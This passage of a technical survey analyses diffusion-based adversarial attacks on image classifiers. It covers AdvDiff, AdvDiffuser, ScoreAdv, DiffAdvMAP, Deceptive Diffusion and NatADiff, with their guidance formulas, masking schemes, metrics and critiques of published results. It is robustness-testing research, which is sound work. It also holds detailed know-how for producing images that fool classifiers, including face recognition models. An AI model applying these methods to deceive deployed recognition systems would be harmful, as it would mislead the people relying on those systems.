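An unconditional diffusion model has learned the distribution $p(x)$ of all its training images without any labels. Adversarial guidance with strength $s$ ideally turns this into a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p_f(y_a\mid x)^s$, where $p_f$ is the target classifier's probability. Since $p(x)$ is a mixture of classes, the share of finished images that really belong to class $c$ is

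$$P(c) \;\propto\; p(c)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid c)}\left[p_f(y_a\mid x)^s\right]$$

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and the classifier gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.9 for every umbrella and 0.0001 for everything else. At strength 1, about 90% of the images would be real umbrellas. At strength 2, more than 99.99% would be. Real classifiers also make confident mistakes, which remain at higher strengths, so the share would rise more slowly. But this attack still fails more completely when the classifier is better.

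The attack uses the same formula as ordinary classifier guidance. When Dhariwal and Nichol raised the guidance strength on their unconditional model, they got the objects they asked for, as they intended. For an attacker, the true label of every one of those images would have flipped to the target class. Even when an unconditional run fools the classifier, someone has to look at the image to know its true label.

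With a class-conditional model, the mixture has only one component, $p(x\mid y)$. A perfect model would produce only images of class $y$ at any guidance strength, but real models sometimes produce images of the wrong class, and guidance favours those mistakes. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) trained a conditional model on ordinary MNIST digits as a control, and a classifier assigned the requested label to 99.5% of its images. When the requested digit was 7, it classified 98% as sevens and the other 2% as threes. Suppose those 2% really were threes, and that the classifier gives "three" a probability of 0.99 for real threes and 0.0001 for real sevens. In the ideal case, an attack at strength 1 from "seven" toward "three" would then return real threes 99.5% of the time.

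Actual sampling doesn't follow the ideal distribution very closely, and some of the 2% may have been classifier errors. Still, it is worth first generating unattacked images for the chosen pair of labels and looking at the ones the classifier already gives the adversarial label.

Classifier-free guidance helps keep images true to their requested label. With weight $w$ in Ho and Salimans' convention, it multiplies the distribution by $p(y\mid x)^w$, where the probability comes from the diffusion model's own predictions. If the model draws a three when asked for a seven, the image should get a low probability of being a seven, so a larger $w$ makes such mistakes less likely. A larger $w$ also makes the images less varied.

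Conditioning the generator on a class does not by itself fix the true label. Song and colleagues' GAN also took the class as an input, yet people confirmed the label for only about half of its images of the digit 1. In Dai and colleagues' mushroom examples, the GAN attack was more likely to draw the adversarial class, while AdvDiff tended to mix some of that class's features into a mushroom. One likely reason is that a GAN uses the label in a single pass, whereas a diffusion model uses it again at every denoising step and can partly undo a shift that makes the picture less like a mushroom.

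Dai and colleagues' numerical evidence on flipped labels is weaker than the evidence from their pictures. They treat a rise in recall as a sign of flipping. Recall rose from 0.21 to 0.35 under the BigGAN attack and from 0.73 to 0.75 under AdvDiff. That fits their account, but recall would also rise if the attack made the images more varied without flipping labels, and the label the tester requested isn't used to calculate it.

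They also report two measures of how much an image differs from a comparison image. LPIPS is a distance between a neural network's features for the two images, so lower means more alike. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. AdvDiff scored 0.03 on LPIPS and 0.96 on SSIM. If the comparison image was the unattacked picture from the same starting noise, the attack hardly changed the picture, and the true label almost certainly held. However, AutoAttack scored 0.21 on SSIM in the same comparison. Its changes of at most 8/255 per value should leave SSIM near 0.5 even in a featureless part of a picture, and usually higher in textured parts, so it isn't clear what the comparison images were.

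An unconditional model is still useful because it needs no labelled training data and makes one noise prediction per step, where classifier-free guidance needs two. It is sometimes the only realistic option, when no public generator covers the target classifier's classes. Face recognition is an extreme case, since each person is a separate class and the CelebA dataset alone has 10,177 people. A tester who uses an unconditional model needs a photograph whose label is already known, and Diff-PGD, for example, combines the two.

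A reference photograph also allows an image-by-image comparison with PGD, but it limits the test to photographs the tester already has. A class-conditional model can keep producing new mushroom images, including ones unlike any in the test set, so it suits a tester looking for unfamiliar failures.

### Reference images and masks

Pasting part of a clean photograph into a half-denoised image would not work well, because the network expects noise everywhere. Attacks that keep part of a reference therefore noise it first, to the level appropriate for the current step, and then combine the two images:

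$$x_{t-1} = (1-m)\odot \tilde{x}_{t-1} + m\odot x^{\mathrm{ref}}_{t-1}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{t-1}$ is the generated image after any adversarial shift, $x^{\mathrm{ref}}_{t-1}$ is the noised reference, and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. The mask $m$ is 1 where the reference is kept and 0 where the generated image is used. The method comes from inpainting, which fills in missing parts of pictures.

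The tester can draw the mask by hand. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) presents Diff-PGD, including a regional version that attacks only inside a mask the tester chooses. Most attacks compute the mask automatically with class activation mapping, which gives a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a classifier's score for a class. GradCAM, a common version, weights the classifier's internal feature maps by their gradients.

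AdvDiffuser, covered below, protects the regions that matter most for the true label, while *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024) protects randomly placed squares. Its attack, AdvDiffVLM, targets models that take images and text. Without a mask, it left obvious adversarial features in particular areas. The attack limits the GradCAM values to between 0.3 and 0.7, turns them into probabilities, samples a position, and restores the noised source image in a square around it. If the probabilities are proportional to the limited values, the most important positions are only 2.3 times as likely to be chosen as the least important. The squares therefore land nearly everywhere over a run, which spreads the changes across the picture but gives the main object little extra protection.

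*TAIGen* (2025) computes the GradCAM map for a randomly chosen wrong class, which locates the parts of the picture that the classifier associates with that class. This map can show where to make changes, but not where the true object is. So a tester who reads that an attack "uses GradCAM" still has to find out which label the map is for, and whether the mask protects the highlighted area or allows changes there.

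Another problem with taking the map from the target classifier is that it highlights what the classifier relies on, which may differ from what people rely on. Collins and colleagues' shark is an example. If a classifier recognises sharks mainly by the sea around them, the mask will protect the sea and leave the shark open to redrawing, which could change the true label. Checking some masks before a large run would catch this, and using a mask from a separate object-segmentation model would avoid it.

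### AdvDiffuser

In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) say that their method can generate images from scratch or condition them on a reference image. Later papers describe it differently. Beerens and colleagues present it as a way to create new images by adding a perturbation at each denoising step, while image-quality comparisons score it by its distance from an existing picture.

They also say where it acts. AdvDiffuser perturbs the predicted clean image, and this steers the noisy image toward a region that the target classifier gets wrong. Descriptions of the attack as PGD during sampling leave out this detail, which affects when the perturbations count. The mean of a DDPM step is a weighted sum of the predicted clean image and the current noisy image:

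$$\mu = w_t\,\hat{x}_0 + v_t\,x_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\beta_t\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

Here $v_t$ is the weight on the noisy image, which this kind of perturbation doesn't change. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to $\hat{x}_0$ and then takes an ordinary DDPM step, the next image moves by $\delta$ times $w_t$, the weight on $\hat{x}_0$. On the standard schedule this weight is about 0.003 at step 500, 0.15 at step 10 and 1 at the last step, so the same perturbation moves the image further in later steps. AdvDiff's variance factor instead makes late shifts smaller. Perturbing $\hat{x}_0$ should therefore mostly change details and leave the composition set in early steps largely intact, although the network can remove part of each change at the next step.

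When there is a reference image, AdvDiffuser adds what Chen and colleagues call adversarial inpainting. The attack uses a class activation map to identify the salient regions, then retains those and perturbs the less important ones. This protects the true label well if the map covers the object. But the attack must then rely mainly on changes to the background, so a classifier that ignores backgrounds should be harder to fool.

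Chen and colleagues tested AdvDiffuser on CIFAR-10, CelebA faces and ImageNet, and report success rates near 100% against the most robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard. They also compared its image quality with that of GA-attack, an earlier unrestricted attack. AdvDiffuser's LPIPS was six times smaller, its FID two to three times smaller, and its SSIM 0.28 higher. LPIPS and SSIM compare an image with a reference, so these two gains show how well the attack preserves the reference, and we can infer little from them about images made from scratch.

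Two other groups have since compared AdvDiffuser with DiffAttack on ImageNet: Dai and colleagues, and Huang and Tang (2025) in *ScoreAdv*, whose own attack is described next.

| Attack | Measured by | FID | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | Dai and colleagues | 26.8 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| DiffAttack | Dai and colleagues | 20.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| AdvDiffuser | Huang and Tang | 45.4 | 0.137 | 0.830 |
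| DiffAttack | Huang and Tang | 48.6 | 0.169 | 0.655 |

The FID levels differ because the image sets differ, but the ranking of the two attacks also changes. DiffAttack has better FID and LPIPS than AdvDiffuser in the first comparison and worse in the second. Only the SSIM ranking stays the same. In Dai and colleagues' version of AdvDiffuser, precision also fell from 0.94 to 0.70, so many images no longer resembled real photographs. This is surprising for an attack designed to protect the main object. A tester can't choose between the two attacks from published numbers because the results depend so much on who ran them.

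### ScoreAdv

ScoreAdv combines a class condition with an optional reference image. Each denoising step first applies classifier-free guidance toward the true label, then the AdvDiff shift toward the adversarial label. If there is a reference image, the attack then noises it to the right level and uses the formula above to blend it in.

The mask comes from ScoreCAM, a form of class activation mapping that needs no gradients. Huang and Tang prefer it because gradients can vanish or become unstable. A layer inside the classifier produces many feature maps, and ScoreCAM weights each one by testing it:

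1. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the reference image by this map, which darkens everything the map doesn't highlight.
3. Run the classifier on the darkened image and record its raw score for the true label.
4. Convert the scores of all the maps into weights with a softmax, add up the weighted maps, and set negative values to zero.

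The printed formula for the last step doesn't enlarge the combined map or rescale it to between 0 and 1, and the blend requires both. The printed algorithm also computes the mask inside the loop over denoising steps, but once per reference is enough because the mask depends only on the reference, the classifier and the true label. Each of the 2,048 feature maps in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer requires a pass through the classifier, so repeating the computation 1,000 times would be very slow.

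ScoreCAM's values are fractions, and repeated blending makes even small ones powerful. Suppose the adversarial shift for some pixel value is the same amount $a$ at every step, and ignore the denoising network's reaction. Each blend keeps a fraction $1-m$ of what has accumulated, so the total can never exceed

$$a\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-m)^k = a\,\frac{1-m}{m}$$

Even a mask value as low as 0.1 limits the attack's total effect to nine steps' worth, however many steps are run, and a value of 0.5 limits it to one step's worth. The attack is nearly unrestricted only where the mask is very close to zero.

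Partial blending also reduces the noise. The reference gets fresh noise each time, and averaging two independent noises in equal parts halves the variance. The network then receives an image with less noise than it was trained on at that step, and may remove some real detail as if it were noise. A mask that contains only zeros and ones avoids both effects, but its edges may be more visible. Huang and Tang don't compare the two kinds of mask.

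They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs covering all 1,000 classes, using Dhariwal and Nichol's pixel-space diffusion model with 1,000 steps and a guidance strength of 0.3. The targeted attack succeeded against ResNet-50 on 97.6% of the images, compared with 92.1% for AdvDiff and 91.4% for AdvDiffuser. The 99.8% that Dai and colleagues report for AdvDiff isn't comparable, because it counts any wrong label as a success.

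ScoreAdv also had the best image quality in its comparison, with an FID of 44.9, an LPIPS of 0.124 and an SSIM of 0.832. Its FID is only 0.5 lower than AdvDiffuser's, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 1,000 images. The comparison doesn't include AdvDiff.

Huang and Tang also report PSNR, which measures the average squared difference from the original on a logarithmic scale. ScoreAdv's 30.8 corresponds to a typical change of about 7 on the 0 to 255 scale. On average, then, images from this "unrestricted" attack are about as close to their references as images from a conventional attack limited to 8/255, although single values may change far more. PGD's PSNR was 23.9. A limit of 8/255 would have kept it above 30, so PGD must have been allowed larger changes, which makes ScoreAdv's advantage over it in image quality less impressive than it looks.

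The choice of map changed the FID far more than the choice between ScoreAdv and AdvDiffuser did:

| Map used for the mask | Success against ResNet-50 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 92.6% | 56.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 93.1% | 54.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 97.6% | 44.9 |

GradCAM++ is a refinement of GradCAM. Huang and Tang don't give the area each mask covers, so the FID may be lower because the ScoreCAM masks were larger and pasted in more of the real photograph. But larger masks should also make the attack less successful, and success increased, so area can't be the whole explanation. Because the comparison has no run without a reference, it doesn't show how much of the quality comes from the reference and how much from the class condition.

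The same method works on face recognition, using the gradient of similarity to another person's face in place of the classifier's gradient. When the attacker had the recognition model's weights, success ranged from 95.0% to 100% across three models and two face datasets. Flips are a particular worry here, because the direct way to raise the similarity is to make the picture look like the other person. These rates would count any such picture as a success.

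### One posterior for several kinds of attack

Each of these methods suits a particular situation, such as a new image, a whole reference photograph or a photograph with a protected region. In *DiffAdvMAP*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) consider this the main limitation of earlier diffusion attacks and treat the situations as one problem in Bayesian statistics.

The idea is to write down everything the attacker wants as conditions on the image and sample from the resulting posterior distribution. If $A$ means "the classifier errs as intended" and $R$ means "the image agrees with the reference where it should", and if $A$ and $R$ are independent given the image, Bayes' rule gives

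$$\log p(x\mid A, R) = \log p(x) + \log p(A\mid x) + \log p(R\mid x) + \text{const.}$$

The diffusion model provides the first term, the prior, which keeps the image natural. DiffAdvMAP's adversarial and reconstruction constraints correspond to the other two terms. A tester can adapt a posterior of this form by changing only the reconstruction term. Without it, the model generates an image from scratch. Applying it to every pixel keeps the whole image close to a photograph, and applying it inside a mask protects only that region.

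ScoreAdv's blend fits this description more closely than it first appears. Rearranging it gives

$$x_{t-1} = \tilde{x}_{t-1} - m\odot\left(\tilde{x}_{t-1} - x^{\mathrm{ref}}_{t-1}\right)$$

Pasting in the noised reference is one step of gradient descent, with step size 1, on half the mask-weighted sum of squared differences between the image and that reference. This makes it a particularly rigid reconstruction constraint. A softer version would pull the image toward the reference without overwriting it, so the diffusion model could keep the boundary between the protected and unprotected parts consistent.

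On ImageNet, Pan and colleagues report that DiffAdvMAP balances image quality, flexibility and transfer better than the unrestricted attacks they compared it with. But the framework doesn't fix the true label by itself, so the label still has to come from a conditional prior or a reference. With an unconditional prior and no reconstruction constraint, the posterior is the same distribution that produced umbrellas at the start of this section.

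### Pixel-space and latent generators

A pixel-space diffusion model denoises the image itself. A latent model denoises a compressed version $u$, which a decoder $D$ then turns into pixels. Since the target classifier only accepts pixels, a latent attack has to send the gradient back through the decoder:

$$\nabla_u \log p_f(y_a\mid D(u)) = J_D(u)^\top\,\nabla_x \log p_f(y_a\mid x)\Big|_{x=D(u)}$$

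where $J_D$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. Dai and colleagues' printed DDPM algorithm passes $x_{t-1}$ straight to the classifier, so someone who runs it with a latent model has to add the decoder, and every guided step then costs an extra pass through it in each direction.

The decoder also restricts the attack. A common latent size for a 256 by 256 image is 64 by 64 positions with three numbers each, or 12,288 numbers for 196,608 pixel values. To first order, a latent attack can change the image only in directions the decoder can produce, and at most 12,288 of these are independent. This excludes many noise-like patterns that a pixel-space attack could use, though probably not all the patterns that fool the classifier.

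Dai and colleagues used a pixel-space model only for MNIST, so their evidence for AdvDiff in pixel space is limited to tiny handwritten digits. Their explanation for why diffusion attacks seldom flip labels is partly that these attacks add small changes to high-dimensional images, while GAN attacks change a low-dimensional vector. Strictly, this describes only the MNIST runs, because the ImageNet runs changed a latent instead of an image. The latent has thousands of numbers, still far more than a GAN's vector, which typically has a hundred or so, but the ImageNet results don't test the explanation as stated.

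ScoreAdv helps fill this gap by applying the same shift to photographs in pixel space. Its 97.6% shows that the shift can work there, at least with a reference image. However, it needs more computation than AdvDiff. Each image takes three rounds of 1,000 steps with two noise predictions per step, or 6,000 predictions at full resolution. AdvDiff's ImageNet settings require 2,000, on smaller latents.

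Other attacks start from a real photograph's latent. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which perturbs a diffusion model's latent space instead of the pixels. Attackers commonly obtain the latent through DDIM inversion, which Alotaibi and Ahmed define as a deterministic procedure that maps a clean image to its latent. The attacker then changes the latent and denoises it.

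Compression loses some detail even without an attack. A tester who uses a latent model with reference photographs should first encode and decode them unchanged, then count how many the classifier gets wrong. These errors come from the compression, but an ordinary success rate would include them as if the attack had caused them.

A latent class-conditional model is the practical starting point for most tests on large photographs. A pixel-space model is worth the extra time when the tester needs to rule out the decoder as a cause of the errors.

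### Training the generator on attacked images

Deceptive Diffusion generates adversarial images without guidance because its training images are already adversarial. Beerens and colleagues ran an untargeted form of PGD on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, and the attack succeeded on 51,918 of them. They trained a diffusion model on these adversarial images with the original labels. They then requested 100 new images of each digit, and the classifier gave 93.6% of the 1,000 images a label other than the one requested.

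The model reproduced the pattern of PGD's mistakes without receiving the wrong labels in training. Its error frequencies and PGD's had a correlation above 0.8 for nine of the ten digits and 0.79 for the other. Beerens and colleagues judged the images convincing by eye but didn't collect human labels, so the share that still shows the right digit is unknown.

Once trained, such a model takes less compute to run than a guided attack, because it needs no classifier gradients. But each target classifier requires a new attacked dataset and a new model, and the tester can't choose the adversarial label. The trained model might still be worthwhile for testing one fixed classifier repeatedly. Guided attacks are more convenient for comparing several classifiers, since the same generator works for all of them.

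The experiment also gives testers a reason to check any generator they download. When Beerens and colleagues replaced only part of the training data with attacked images, the classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. A tester who unknowingly used such a generator would find classification errors even with the guidance strength set to zero.

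## What the classifier is shown, and why its gradient adds hidden perturbations

Most image classifiers learn from clean photographs, but the image in a diffusion run contains a lot of noise until near the end. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on clean 64 by 64 CelebA faces to recognise one attribute, "female", and tested it at every noise level of a 400-step schedule. Its accuracy fell to chance before step 100. At that step the face has a weight of 0.88 and the noise 0.48, so a person could probably still recognise the face.

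On the 1,000-step DDPM schedule, the same noise level occurs at about step 157, so a classifier this sensitive would give a useful gradient only in the last sixth of the run. Larger networks and larger images may allow more noise, but the early steps are a problem for any classifier trained only on clean images. A tester can give the classifier the noisy image anyway, give it the predicted clean image instead, or train a classifier on noisy images.

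### Using the noisy image anyway

AdvDiff passes the noisy image straight to the classifier, which takes the least compute. Small shifts add up over a run only if the gradient points in similar directions from one step to the next, and on noisy images it often doesn't. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) guided an unconditional diffusion model toward one of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. Their classifier, trained without noise, was right on 99.2% of clean images and 26.7% of noisy ones, where guessing would give 25%. For most of the run, its gradients at successive steps were almost at right angles, as random directions would be. A hundred equal shifts at right angles to each other move the image only as far as ten such shifts in the same direction.

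The table gives the share of finished images that the guiding classifier assigned to the requested ball. Adam is an optimiser that averages recent gradients and divides each value by its typical recent size.

| Classifier trained on | Classifier's input | Adam | Assigned to requested class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Noisy image | No | 15.6% | 126.5 |
| Clean images | Noisy image | Yes | 15.6% | 127.5 |
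| Clean images | Predicted clean image | No | 39.1% | 103.3 |
| Clean images | Predicted clean image | Yes | 85.9% | 24.3 |
| Noisy images | Noisy image | No | 96.9% | 26.6 |
| Noisy images | Predicted clean image | No | 81.3% | 38.1 |

The FIDs are rough because each row comes from only 64 images, but the gaps between rows are large. Adam didn't help with the noisy input, since the average of useless gradients is also useless.

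AdvDiff nevertheless fools its target classifier almost every time, even though it shows the classifier noisy images. One reason is that an attack needs much less from the gradient than class guidance does. In the last steps the image is nearly clean, so the classifier works again, and a tiny change is enough to fool it. Vaeth and colleagues also tuned their step size for the noise-trained classifier, whereas an attacker can raise the guidance strength until the target classifier fails.

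### Using the predicted clean image

The predicted clean image contains little noise even early in the run. In the CelebA experiment, it kept the clean-trained classifier's accuracy high at noise levels where it had been guessing. The attack still has to shift $x_t$, so the gradient must pass back through the denoising network:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(y_a\mid\hat{x}_0) = J^\top\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid\hat{x}_0), \qquad J=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(I-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial\varepsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

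Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted clean image with respect to the noisy one. Computing the product requires storing the denoising network's activations at each step and backpropagating through the network, which takes much more memory and time. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. An attack that perturbs the predicted clean image directly, as AdvDiffuser does, can skip the backward pass through the denoising network by stopping the gradient at $\hat{x}_0$.

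However, $J$ also does something useful. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, relate it to the covariance of the finished image given the noisy one. With the scaling used here, an ideal denoiser has

$$J = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)$$

(They print a different power of $\bar\alpha_t$.) So $J$ keeps the parts of the gradient in directions where the finished picture is still uncertain, and shrinks the rest.

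For example, suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and natural images vary in one direction with a standard deviation of 1. In a second direction, which looks like faint noise, they vary by only 0.01, or about one level on the 0 to 255 scale. If both are Gaussian, then at step 100 of the DDPM schedule $J$ multiplies the gradient by 0.95 in the first direction and by 0.0009 in the second. At step 1, the last step of the run, the factor for the second direction is about 0.5. Differentiating through the denoiser therefore filters out hidden perturbations for most of the run, but not at the very end.

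The predicted clean image is also an average over all the pictures that could still emerge, a flaw that a better network would not fix. Halfway through a run, these pictures might include mushrooms with red caps and others with brown caps, so the classifier receives a blurred mixture. The attacker wants the average of the classifier's probabilities over the possible pictures, but gets its probability for the average picture. These can be very different, and Shen and colleagues cite a proof that the second does not approximate the first in general.

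The gradient is still somewhat unstable when the classifier is shown the predicted clean image. In their 2025 paper, Vaeth and colleagues noised the same face to adjacent levels with the same noise and measured how much the gradient changed. It changed far less with the predicted clean image than with the noisy one, but still more than a noise-trained classifier's gradient. A moving average that gives each new gradient a weight of 1% removed most of the remaining difference. Adam made the gradient less stable at high noise levels, which is hard to reconcile with its success on sports balls. The simple average is therefore the safer choice, but it responds slowly. After 100 steps, gradients from before those steps still have 37% of their original weight, which matters if the sampler has only 200 steps.

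### Training a classifier on noisy images

A noise-trained classifier gives the best guidance in the table, and Shen and colleagues explain why. They prove that if a loss lies between 0 and $C$, averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ limits its slope to

$$\frac{C}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

however jagged the original loss was. Training on noisy images has a similar averaging effect, so the classifier's output can't change sharply over a tiny distance.

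Guidance from the new classifier helps anyone who wants a picture of an umbrella, but it causes two problems for an attacker. The new classifier is not the one under test, so the two may make different errors. Its gradient also tends to add real features of the class, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's runs, so an attack would often change the image's true class.

A possible compromise is to train a noise-aware network to reproduce the target classifier's outputs instead of the dataset's labels. Shen and colleagues describe this kind of training for ordinary guidance. The copy would probably share the target's broader mistakes, such as relying on the sea to recognise sharks, but not its sensitivity to tiny perturbations. However, every new target would need its own copy. For most tests, the predicted clean image is the better default input if memory allows, and the noisy image is adequate if the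 attack acts only in the last steps.

### Images that only the classifier assigns to the class

Ordinary guidance can fail with a classifier trained on clean images, even when the classifier is given the predicted clean image. Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird" and plotted the classifier's loss at every step. The loss oscillated early in the run and then dropped quickly. It became low both in an example where guidance succeeded and in one where guidance failed and the image did not show an indigo bird.

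They also followed each classifier's gradient without the diffusion model, starting from a random background and taking 1,000 steps toward "cock" and "goldfinch". The noise-trained classifier's gradients produced something resembling the bird, while ResNet-50's produced nothing recognisable. These individual examples don't show how often guidance fails in this way, but they do show that a low loss is poor evidence that the image shows the intended class. *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, by Dinh, Liu and Xu, likewise lists adversarial effects and lack of diversity as the two main problems with classifier guidance.

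Collins and colleagues cite both Shen's paper and *GradCheck* for the claim that guidance from a non-robust classifier typically produces coherent images that only that classifier assigns to the requested class. Shen's examples support this, but the noisy-input runs in *GradCheck* failed differently, because even the guiding classifier assigned only 15.6% of those images to the requested class. Guidance produces a misclassified image only when the gradient is good enough to change the classifier's prediction but too poor to form the object.

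In the mechanism that Collins and colleagues suggest, the diffusion model pulls the image toward natural pictures, while the classifier's gradient pulls it toward the nearest point that the classifier assigns to the requested class. PGD can find such a point very close to almost every natural image. Turning a mushroom into an umbrella would take large changes, which a class-conditional model would counteract at every step. Adding a faint pattern to the mushroom takes much smaller changes, keeps the image close to natural pictures, and still makes the classifier label it an umbrella.

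In the Gaussian example, an ideal DDIM sampler with many steps would keep only 3% of a shift in the direction of the faint pattern if the shift were made at step 100, 22% if at step 10, and 71% if at step 1. It would keep all of a shift in the direction where natural images vary widely, at any of these steps. The denoiser therefore erases most early hidden perturbations, and those in the finished image come mainly from the end of the run. This fits the late drop in Shen's loss curves.

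### Models that predict noise, velocity or the clean image

The diffusion models discussed so far predict noise, but some newer ones predict the clean image or the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) argues that this choice affects how easily guidance goes wrong. In the title, "on the manifold" means among realistic images.

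Their argument starts from how each model recovers the clean image. If the noisy image is $(1-n)\,x_0 + n\,\varepsilon$, an error of size $\delta$ in the network's output becomes the following error in the clean image:

| Network predicts | Error in the clean image | At $n=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | $\delta\,n/(1-n)$ | $9\,\delta$ |
| Velocity | $\delta\,n$ | $0.9\,\delta$ |
| Clean image | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |

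These factors don't settle the matter, because $\delta$ can differ between the three kinds of network. When the input is nearly all noise, the noise is easy to predict but the picture is hard. Ideal networks of all three kinds would give the same clean image. Lee and Lee therefore also rely on earlier work on how $\delta$ grows. For noise prediction, it grows with the total number of pixel values, while for clean-image prediction it grows with the much smaller number of ways in which natural images vary.

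They tested this on points from two crossed lines, embedded in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. The models differed only in whether they predicted the clean image, the velocity or the noise. Under strong guidance in 512 dimensions, 93.3% of the clean-image model's samples stayed near a line, compared with 21.5% for the velocity model and 0.5% for the noise model. Real data would score 95%, only slightly higher than the clean-image model.

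The differences on photographs were smaller. Lee and Lee guided ImageNet models toward 143 bird species and checked the results with a separate classifier. At settings where that classifier recognised about 26.6% of the images, the FID between the generated birds and real birds of the requested species was 32.9 for a clean-image model, 34.7 for a velocity model and 38.1 for a noise model. The velocity and noise models share an architecture and a latent space, so their gap is good evidence about the effect of the prediction target. The clean-image model is larger and works on pixels, so comparing it with a velocity model that also works on pixels helps to separate these effects. The pixel velocity model's FID improved from 44.1 to 36.2 under moderate guidance and then worsened to 47.7, while the clean-image model's FID kept improving to 30.6.

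None of these were attacks, and the better result for guidance may be worse for an attacker. Lee and Lee want the image to change from one species to another while staying realistic, but an attack that did this would change the image's true label. A clean-image model may produce better-looking pictures with fewer hidden perturbations, but a tester would have to check whether the image's class had really changed.

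### How NatADiff works

NatADiff tries to fool the classifier with visible features instead of a hidden pattern. Collins and colleagues observed that natural adversarial samples often contain something associated with the wrong class. For example, ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow. NatADiff combines four changes to adversarial guidance.

The first is to average over image transformations. Cropping or rotating an image often breaks a hidden perturbation, while a visible umbrella remains an umbrella. NatADiff therefore transforms the predicted clean image in several ways, averages the classifier's raw scores $h$ over the results, and differentiates the log probability of the adversarial label:

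$$g = \nabla_{x_t}\log p_{y_a}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} h\big(T_i(\hat{x}_0)\big)\right)$$

where $T_1,\dots,T_K$ are the transformations and $p_{y_a}$ converts the averaged scores into a probability. Shen and colleagues had used a similar average to stop ordinary guidance from producing misread images. With ten transformations, even ResNet-50's accumulated gradients began to show the colour and shape of the bird. Noise would also work in principle, but a good average in so many dimensions would need far too many noisy copies. The transformations are cheap, since only the guiding network has to process them. In Shen's test with another guiding network, using ten raised the time per step from 0.54 to 0.57 seconds.

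The second change, which DPAC also makes, is to divide $g$ by its length.

The third change, boundary guidance, uses the diffusion model's own knowledge of the two classes. Besides the true label, the model receives a prompt for both, such as "banana and burger". Let $v_y$ be the difference between the noise predictions with the true label and with no label, and let $v_{\text{both}}$ be the same for the combined prompt. With the published setting of equal weights $w=7.5$, the noise prediction is

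$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + w\big[(1-b)\,v_y + b\,v_{\text{both}}\big] - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

The boundary weight $b$, written $\mu$ in the paper, sets how far the picture moves toward the overlap of the two classes. At the default of 0.2, the model has a weight of 6 on "burger" and 1.5 on "banana and burger". At $b=0$, the formula reduces to AdvDiff-style guidance with the averaged and normalised gradient.

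Finally, time-travel sampling repeats some denoising steps. After going from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, the sampler adds back one step's worth of noise,

$$x_t \leftarrow \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z$$

and denoises again. This gives the diffusion model another chance to repair what the guidance damaged. Shen and colleagues explain it with a lemma about adding the same amount of noise to two different images. If the images are one noise standard deviation apart, the total variation distance between the resulting distributions, which runs from 0 to 1, is only 0.38. If they are four apart, it is 0.95. The noise thus hides small differences and leaves large ones intact. They also derive a bound on how fast repeated steps restore the natural distribution, but for images with thousands of values the guaranteed improvement per repeat is practically zero.

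NatADiff runs the denoising steps between timesteps 800 and 500 five times each. Repeating them can repair the composition, but it happens too early to remove hidden perturbations added in the last steps. The attack uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a latent model that takes text prompts, with 200 DDIM steps, and starts applying the classifier's gradient at timestep 700. One attempt therefore takes about 440 denoising steps with three noise predictions each, and about 300 of those steps need a backward pass through the decoder and the diffusion network. If the classifier doesn't give the answer the attacker wants, NatADiff runs again with a higher strength, up to five attempts in all. An image took 103 seconds on average, compared with 13.5 seconds for AdvDiff's guidance on the same hardware.

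### What each part of NatADiff contributes

Collins and colleagues tested the parts against ResNet-50, with a random adversarial label for each image. The averages below cover nine classifiers, including ResNet-50. "Natural errors" refers to ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that classifiers get wrong.

| Setting | Success against ResNet-50 | Average success | FID to ordinary photographs | FID to natural errors |
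|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0$ | 95.2% | 52.1% | 67.7 | 78.9 |
| $b=0.2$ | 96.9% | 56.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| $b=0.2$, no transformations | 98.7% | 48.7% | 56.7 | 81.7 |
| $b=0.5$ | 98.5% | 69.5% | 61.7 | 80.1 |

At the default setting, the transformations add 8.1 points to the average success rate, while boundary guidance adds only 4.7 and improves the FID to natural errors by 1.6. These gains are weak support for the claim that the attack needs boundary guidance to reach natural-looking errors. The table has no row for time travel because the paper illustrates its effect on a single picture.

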